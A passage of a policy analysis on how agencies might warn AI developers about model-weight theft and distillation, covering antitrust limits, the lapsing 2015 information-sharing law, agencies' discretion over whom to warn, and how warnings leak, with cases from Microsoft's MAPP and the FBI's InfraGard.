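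Antitrust may not be the main obstacle. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from more legal protection, and the Just Security article was written by people who had drafted a proposal for such a law and advised the sponsors of a bill. In September, OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not see the need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. None had asked for a meeting, Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported.

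Still, a lobbyist can be comfortable with general talks about safety while company lawyers stop an engineer from sending account data to a rival. The testimony is good evidence that the lawyers have been cautious, but it doesn't show that the law requires such caution.

### The case for a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a rule that protects companies from liability if they stay within stated limits. The main argument for one here is speed. A company can ask the FTC for an advisory opinion or the Justice Department for a business review, but the answer often takes months. An engineer who finds that a distiller has opened 10,000 accounts wants to call a rival that afternoon. Startups have fewer lawyers and may decide the call isn't worth the trouble.

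Federal guidance has also shrunk. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors without replacing them. They opened an inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The FTC's announcement listed information sharing among the possible topics. In its comments, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

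The agencies do not appear to have issued any new guidance since. In September, Woodward said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to deal with AI. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough or the agencies needed to be clearer.

New guidance would leave companies exposed to private and state lawsuits, so some lawmakers want a statute. Two senators and two representatives from both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July. It would protect companies that share information or help one another to counter six kinds of AI risk. One is theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that poses a significant threat to national security.

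That would remove most of the doubt about distillation, but the bill could be awkward to use when nobody knows who the attacker is. A company that relied on the protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. A developer can see suspicious accounts without being able to tell whether a foreign state is behind them. It might need that information from the government before it could confidently contact a rival, so selective warning would also affect which developers could use the law.

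### The case against a wide exemption

The same bill would protect agreements to delay the development or release of models if companies notified the Justice Department first. Such agreements are far more controversial than sharing indicators. A joint delay reduces what customers can buy, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that it could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

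Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover some safety discussions, as part of a proposal to slow AI development. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought they were asking for barriers to competition. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under a waiver.

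Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division in the previous administration, also argued that legitimate collaboration on security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it, Mondaq reported. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries in their comments to the federal inquiry. They also singled out information sharing as an area to watch, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

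A wide exemption would be especially risky if the companies could choose the group's members. Members could share defenses, keep a rival out, and then tell customers that the rival was less secure.

Congress could get most of the benefit by adding large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts to the 2015 law's definition of a cybersecurity threat. This narrow change would keep the existing ban on exchanging prices and plans. Developers could then compare suspicious accounts, but they still couldn't agree to delay their models, which they don't need to do to identify who is behind the accounts.

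### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 law was due to last ten years, and Congress has since renewed it for only months at a time.

| Protection due to end | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Let it lapse during a government shutdown, then revived it |
| 30 January 2026 | Let it lapse briefly, then renewed it on 3 February, backdated to the first expiry |
| 30 September 2026 | Extended it in a stopgap spending bill |
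| 11 December 2026 | Has not yet renewed it |

The dates come from Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*, Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) and ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*.

The House has passed a longer renewal. Section 1706 of its annual defense policy bill would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of artificial intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Defining AI might not settle the question about distillation, because that question depends on what counts as a threat. On 1 November, 35 business associations urged congressional leaders to keep the section in the final bill. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing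 law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities were among the industries behind the request.

The outcome is uncertain. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version in July. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defense bill's future as uncertain, with Democrats preparing to take control of both chambers. Negotiators were still working on a final text later that month, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

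If the law expires, an exchange between developers on 10 December will stay protected, but one on 12 December will not. Congress could backdate another renewal, though a lawyer can't count on that. The 2014 statement would still apply, and sharing a malicious address would probably still be legal. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing. Companies may be more cautious about sharing information on distillation, which they have less practice doing.

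A lapse of the 2015 law should not stop CISA from warning companies. The agency's power to share threat information comes from another part of the U.S. Code, which doesn't appear to expire with that law.

### Meetings without the old protection

Officials may want to brief several developers together. For years, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council gave companies a protected setting for such discussions. The Department of Homeland Security abolished the council in 2025 and replaced it 15 months later with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI.

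The charter of DHS's new threat-sharing body omits the liability protections that companies valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Those protections had let executives discuss incidents in a group with less fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. Health-ISAC is an information sharing center for healthcare organizations, so it has an interest in seeing the protections restored.

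While the 2015 law remains in force, it would still cover AI developers exchanging indicators at a meeting. The risk comes when they start discussing competitive plans, for example if an official describes a theft and someone asks whether everyone should postpone their next release. The official's presence doesn't make that discussion safe. An agency could avoid much of the problem by briefing each developer separately, or by having an antitrust lawyer attend and keep the discussion to the agenda.

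### May an agency choose whom to warn?

Antitrust law doesn't apply to the federal government, so it does not stop an agency from favoring one developer. The 2015 law does address one form of favoritism. Section 1507(h) states that nothing in the law permits an agency to make a company's access to indicators depend on whether it supplies any in return.

The clause is weaker than a ban. An agency can't use the 2015 law to justify cutting off a startup that has nothing to contribute, but if it shares indicators under some other legal power, it could argue that the clause doesn't apply. The clause doesn't cover other reasons for exclusion, such as a company's size or politics. It restricts only federal agencies, so the Frontier Model Forum could require its members to contribute.

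The rest of the law favors the agencies. Sharing an indicator with B gives C no right to similar information. CISA has even more freedom under the U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, which leaves the decision to provide help or information to the director's "sole and unreviewable discretion". CISA may also refuse a sharing agreement with a company or end one for any reason. The same section requires the agency's center to share timely and relevant information where practicable, but a company has no right to demand it.

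### Can an excluded company sue?

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a company harmed by an agency's decision ask a federal court to set it aside as arbitrary. Courts can't do so when Congress has left the decision to the agency's discretion, and "sole and unreviewable" is about as clear as such language gets. A developer that CISA left out would therefore probably lose if it sued.

That clause doesn't protect the FBI or the intelligence agencies. But a court can order an agency to act only if the law requires the specific action, and a developer would struggle to find a law requiring one of them to warn it. The 2013 executive order on reports that identify a targeted company comes closest, but courts rarely let companies enforce executive orders.

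A constitutional claim might have a better chance. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims even though the law left dismissals to the director's discretion. A developer could similarly argue that officials violated the First Amendment by removing it from a warning list to punish its public criticism. The California judge's finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic suggests that a court might be receptive. But the developer would have to know that it had missed a warning, and the government could refuse to produce secret evidence.

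### When telling a rival reveals the victim's secrets

An agency can also break the law by telling a company too much. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. In the five-developer case, the full warning included the structure of the stolen model and samples of its output. If the model belongs to A and the agency sends these details to B, it may be giving B part of A's design.

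Officials could argue that their authority to share threat information permits this, but that argument would be weak if they could have found the owner without revealing the design. Developers could deposit digital fingerprints of their weight files with the agency in advance. The agency could then check the foreign files against all five sets of fingerprints without showing the files to anyone or alerting a developer. A fingerprint matches only an exact copy, so the check would fail if a thief had converted the files to another format. The agency would then need an expert whom all five developers trusted to compare the models in confidence.

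## How do warnings leak, and does a wider circle make leaks likelier?

Even a lawful warning can reach the wrong people, and sending it to more companies makes that more likely. But the number of people who read a warning can matter more than the number of companies that receive it. The company that most needs the warning may also be the easiest for the attacker to spy on.

### How a warning gets out

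What a leak costs depends on how the warning gets out and who ends up with it.

| Route | Cost to the source | Cost to the victim | Cost to other recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipient passes the warning on | Severe if it reaches the attacker, slight if it stops at a rival | Rivals can use the news to win customers | Officials may suspect all of them |
| An intruder reads it on a recipient's network | The attacker can hunt for the source while the agency still relies on it | The intruder can delete evidence or copy files faster | They search for tools the attacker has already dropped |
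| An employee who read it joins another company | Usually slight | A rival learns of the breach | Their own plans for responding may leave with the employee |
| A filing or the press reveals it | The attacker learns what the government knew | Customers and investors react | Customers ask whether they were hit too |
| A change in defenses alerts the intruder | Slight, if the company could have found the intruder itself | The intruder may leave before investigators learn what is missing | The intruder may hide better on their networks |

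If one company changes its defenses, it reveals little about the source of a warning because the intruder can't tell whether the company had help. But if five developers all reset their passwords on the same afternoon, the intruder will guess that somebody warned them. Unless files are still leaving the network, the less likely victims could wait until their next routine maintenance to reset theirs.

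Job changes are hard to prevent because security staff are in demand. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reported that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 the year before. OpenAI hired 22 and Nvidia 16. Some of these people will probably move between rivals, and they will still remember any warnings they have read. Confidentiality agreements should therefore bind each person who reads a warning, even after they leave the company.

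### Microsoft's early notices to security firms

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has had a proven leak and a suspected one. Since 2008 it has given security firms details of flaws in Microsoft's products before the company releases a patch, so they can protect their customers. These include instructions for triggering a flaw and sample attack code, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement.

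In March 2012, Microsoft patched a critical flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Attack code appeared online within hours. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognized his own work in it. He had given his code to the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to manufacturers, but the initiative denied leaking it. The published code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. Writing for Microsoft, Wee (2012) said in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* that the details appeared to match what the company had sent to MAPP members.

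Two months later, Microsoft announced that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its agreement. Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*, said that Microsoft had removed DPTech and tightened its controls. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* reported that Microsoft did not explain how it had identified the firm or exactly what the firm had done. The finding of a breach is therefore Microsoft's own, and DPTech's motive is unknown. The damage was probably limited, because the patch was already out and Microsoft knew of no public code that could do more than put a machine out of service.

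The second case, in 2025, concerned SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025) reports that Microsoft told members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and that it first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 8 July, but its first patches were incomplete. Attackers, including two groups that Microsoft links to the Chinese state, took over more than 400 servers, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

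Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative thought that someone in MAPP had probably used the information to build the attacks. He could not say which member, and he said it was speculation that the firm was in China. But people outside MAPP knew of the flaws too, because a researcher had demonstrated them at a hacking contest in May. The attackers could also have found the flaws independently.

The dates fall 14 days, five days and one day before the patch, which fits reports that MAPP releases information in stages. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* quoted Childs as saying that the first notice goes out two weeks ahead, while The Morning Telegraph reported that a small group gets five days and most members get one. This weakly suggests that if a member leaked the flaws, it was more likely one that heard early, since a firm told on 7 July would have had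 only hours to pass them to an attacker.

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that, after an investigation, Microsoft limited what it shares with members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members now get a general written description instead of attack code. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that favors tougher measures against China, argued that the restriction "appears to confirm" that Beijing was passing MAPP information to hackers. That goes too far, because a company can sensibly restrict access without proof of a leak. FDD also mentions reports that Microsoft suspected a MAPP leak before the 2021 attacks on its Exchange email software, which hit tens of thousands of organizations, but that was also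 only a suspicion.

Microsoft's restriction makes sense even if no member leaked anything. FDD notes that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with national intelligence work and to report flaws they discover. It is unclear whether the reporting requirement covers flaws learned from Microsoft, but a non-disclosure agreement is weak protection against a government that can order a member to break it.

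### The impostor in InfraGard

Microsoft knew which firms it was telling, but in 2022 the FBI apparently admitted an impostor to InfraGard, its program for sharing threat information with people who run or protect critical infrastructure.

According to KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site, a hacker calling themselves USDoD applied to join InfraGard in November 2022 in the name of the chief executive of a large American financial company. The application gave the executive's real phone number but an email address that the hacker controlled. InfraGard approved the application within weeks. Members needed a one-time code to log in but could choose to receive it by email, so the hacker never needed the phone. A friend then wrote a short program to download other members' contact details through a feature that helped members find one another. On 10 December, the hacker offered the data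 for sale at $50,000.

Much of this is the hacker's own account. KrebsOnSecurity confirmed that the hacker could send messages inside InfraGard under the executive's name, because a member received one. The executive said the FBI had never been in touch about an application. The FBI acknowledged only a "potential false account". InfraGard had more than 80,000 members, but the hacker said only about 47,000 records had unique email addresses and none had Social Security numbers or birth dates (Bajak, 2022, *Hacker says they broke into FBI's 80,000-member InfraGard database*). Brazilian police have since reportedly arrested a man on suspicion of being USDoD (KrebsOnSecurity, 2024).

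Nothing in these accounts suggests that the hacker obtained a secret warning. But a list of the people who receive warnings is valuable because an attacker can use it to choose whose email to break into. The hacker was also writing to other executives as the fake member, hoping to get more information. A list of the people at AI developers whom officials can call at night would be much shorter than InfraGard's and more useful to a foreign spy.

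An attacker who gets into a warning system can also send false warnings. In November 2021, another hacker used a flaw in an FBI portal to send thousands of hoax emails from a real FBI address, according to KrebsOnSecurity. In the earlier example, a false report of stolen weights cost developer A $250 million. A developer should therefore call the agency on a number it already has before shutting anything down.

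### When the victim is the least safe recipient

If developer A's model weights appear to have been stolen, A's network is the one most likely to have an intruder reading its email. Warning only A keeps the circle small, but the thief may read the warning.

Outsiders have recently broken into the largest developers' systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reported that researchers from Hacktron AI got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and used them to reach internal systems, including the main code store, which OpenAI said did not hold model weights. In October, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had reached Anthropic's channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic account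 records. Both intruders were security companies, but a foreign state that got in the same way could have read any warning posted in those systems.

In early December, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. It cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3, which she considered well below what is needed against China. Gupta reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Rosen also wanted the government to give the developers classified threat assessments.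 The developers probably do need these assessments, but their weak security would make the assessments easier to steal.

Warnings may also leak through a company's own employees. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing says he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. If the allegations are true, the device could have recorded a warning that an official delivered in that room.

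Sometimes the chief executive is the wrong person to tell. In November 2026, the press reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of gathering information for Beijing. Outlook India's *Did Trump Know?*, citing the New York Times, reported that about a year earlier officials had briefed President Trump on their concerns.

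Investigations continue, and the suspicion remains disputed. China denied any espionage, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets. According to Business Today's *No evidence Alice Huang was directed by Chinese intelligence to spy*, officials said at a later briefing that Chinese intelligence had approached Alice Huang and that she had stayed in contact with it, but that they had no sign she had disclosed anything significant.

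A warning about someone close to an executive is hard to deliver. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security professional speaks up, the executive may be "emotionally invested and unwilling to listen". Each developer should therefore name a second contact, such as an independent director, whom officials can reach without going through the chief executive.

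The Nvidia case also shows that a warning can leak without a company's help. Reporters learned of a classified memo sent to senior officials, reportedly including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Free Press Journal's *Classified US Memo Raises National Security Concerns Over Nvidia CEO*. Ma noted reports that surveillance had revealed what Alice Huang was telling Beijing. Even if those reports overstated what she had passed on, Chinese intelligence would have learned from them that Americans had been watching.

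### How fast the risk grows

If each of *n* recipients has the same chance *q* of leaking a warning, and no leak affects another, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each warned company has a 2 percent chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is 2 percent with one company and 9.6 percent with five. The 2 percent is invented, since agencies don't publish how often warnings leak. We can still use it to check the earlier examples, in which each company warned added 8 points of harm. For leaks alone to account for those 8 points, a leak would have to do 400 points of harm, four times the value of reaching the owner. That might be right if a leak could expose a human source whom the foreign state could kill, but it seems far too high if the leak would reveal only a list of internet addresses.

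Companies don't read warnings, though. People do, and the formula works for them too. Suppose each reader has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking.

| Companies | Readers in each | Total readers | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 18% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 22% |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 22% |

Telling two people at each of five companies is much safer than telling fifty people at one. Dropping one company from a circle of five with ten readers each lowers the risk of a leak from 22 to 18 percent, while limiting each of the five to two readers lowers it to 4.9 percent. The number of readers should also include the officials who read the warning. A warning sent to InfraGard's 80,000 members would almost certainly leak even if each member had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak, so an agency should treat anything it sends to such a group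 as public.

A single trusted person can cause a leak. Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defense contractor, sold a Russian broker eight hacking tools meant only for the US government and its allies. A court sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026). He leaked tools rather than warnings, but keeping the number of companies small would not have stopped him.

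The formula holds only if leaks are independent, and they often aren't. If all five developers used the same chat service and a warning could leak only through a break-in there, one break-in would expose all five, and the chance of a leak would be 2 percent rather than 9.6 percent. As long as each developer's chance stays at 2 percent, the total chance is between 2 and 10 percent however the leaks are related, so 9.6 percent is close to the worst case.

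The bigger error is to assume that each company's chance of leaking stays the same as the circle widens. People may be more careless with something that fifty others know, and a deliberate leaker is less afraid of being caught. If widening the circle to five companies raised each one's chance to 4 percent, the chance of at least one leak would be 18 percent. The risk also grows with time, from 2 percent per month at each of five companies to a combined 45 percent over six months, so a secret that has to last only two weeks can safely go to more people.

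Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak a warning. Suppose an intruder inside A's network raises A's chance of leaking to 10 percent, while the other four stay at 2 percent each. Telling only A then carries a higher risk of a leak than telling the other four, which carries a 7.8 percent risk. Telling all five carries a 17 percent risk. A still needs the warning most, so the agency should concentrate on how it tells A.

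### Which safeguards work

**Delivering a warning outside the company's network** helps most when the company may have an intruder. FBI agents already prefer to warn companies in person. For a suspected theft of weights, the official should confirm the contact's identity by phone, then meet them away from the company's offices. The call matters because, in the InfraGard case, the FBI had the executive's real number but apparently approved the application without reaching the executive. The company should then keep its notes out of Slack, its code store and any AI tool that searches internal documents. An intruder watching the network may still notice engineers searching the logs, so the engineers can first copy the logs to a separate system and search them there.

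**Sanitized text**, such as a tear line, makes a leak less damaging but not less likely. Microsoft limits the damage this way by giving written descriptions to members that might have to share what they receive. But a defender who gets only a description may need longer to build a protection. Removing details also can't hide that the government knows something, which could be enough to get a lone human source inside a foreign unit killed.

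**Individually marked copies** help an agency find out who leaked. The agency could slightly vary the wording or order for each recipient without changing any technical detail that defenders need. In the 2012 case, Microsoft's markers helped narrow the search to its own program, though it is not known whether they also identified DPTech. Marks are useless against someone who describes the warning over the phone, and recipients who compare copies may notice the differences. The agency also has to recover a copy, which it may never do if a spy quietly acts on the warning. Marking is still worth doing because it takes little effort and, mainly, because it may deter careless or disloyal employees.

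**Staged release** shortens the time that most recipients must keep the warning secret, and it gives investigators fewer suspects if the warning leaks early. But it leaves the later groups exposed for longer. If the reported MAPP schedule is right, most members first heard about the SharePoint flaws on the day the attacks began. Staging works well for a flaw that only a few companies can fix, but badly for a theft in progress, because the developer whose weights are being stolen could be in the last group.

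**Expulsion** can deter a firm that values its membership, and it stops a proven leaker from leaking again. Microsoft's removal of DPTech did not prevent later suspicions about other members, however. Expulsion is the wrong response when a spy has stolen the warning from the recipient, because it gives the company a reason to hide the theft. An agency should promise not to expel a company that promptly reports a leak, and should instead replace the contact or change the method of delivery. If a developer leaks deliberately, officials can stop sending it details but still call if its own weights appear on a foreign computer.
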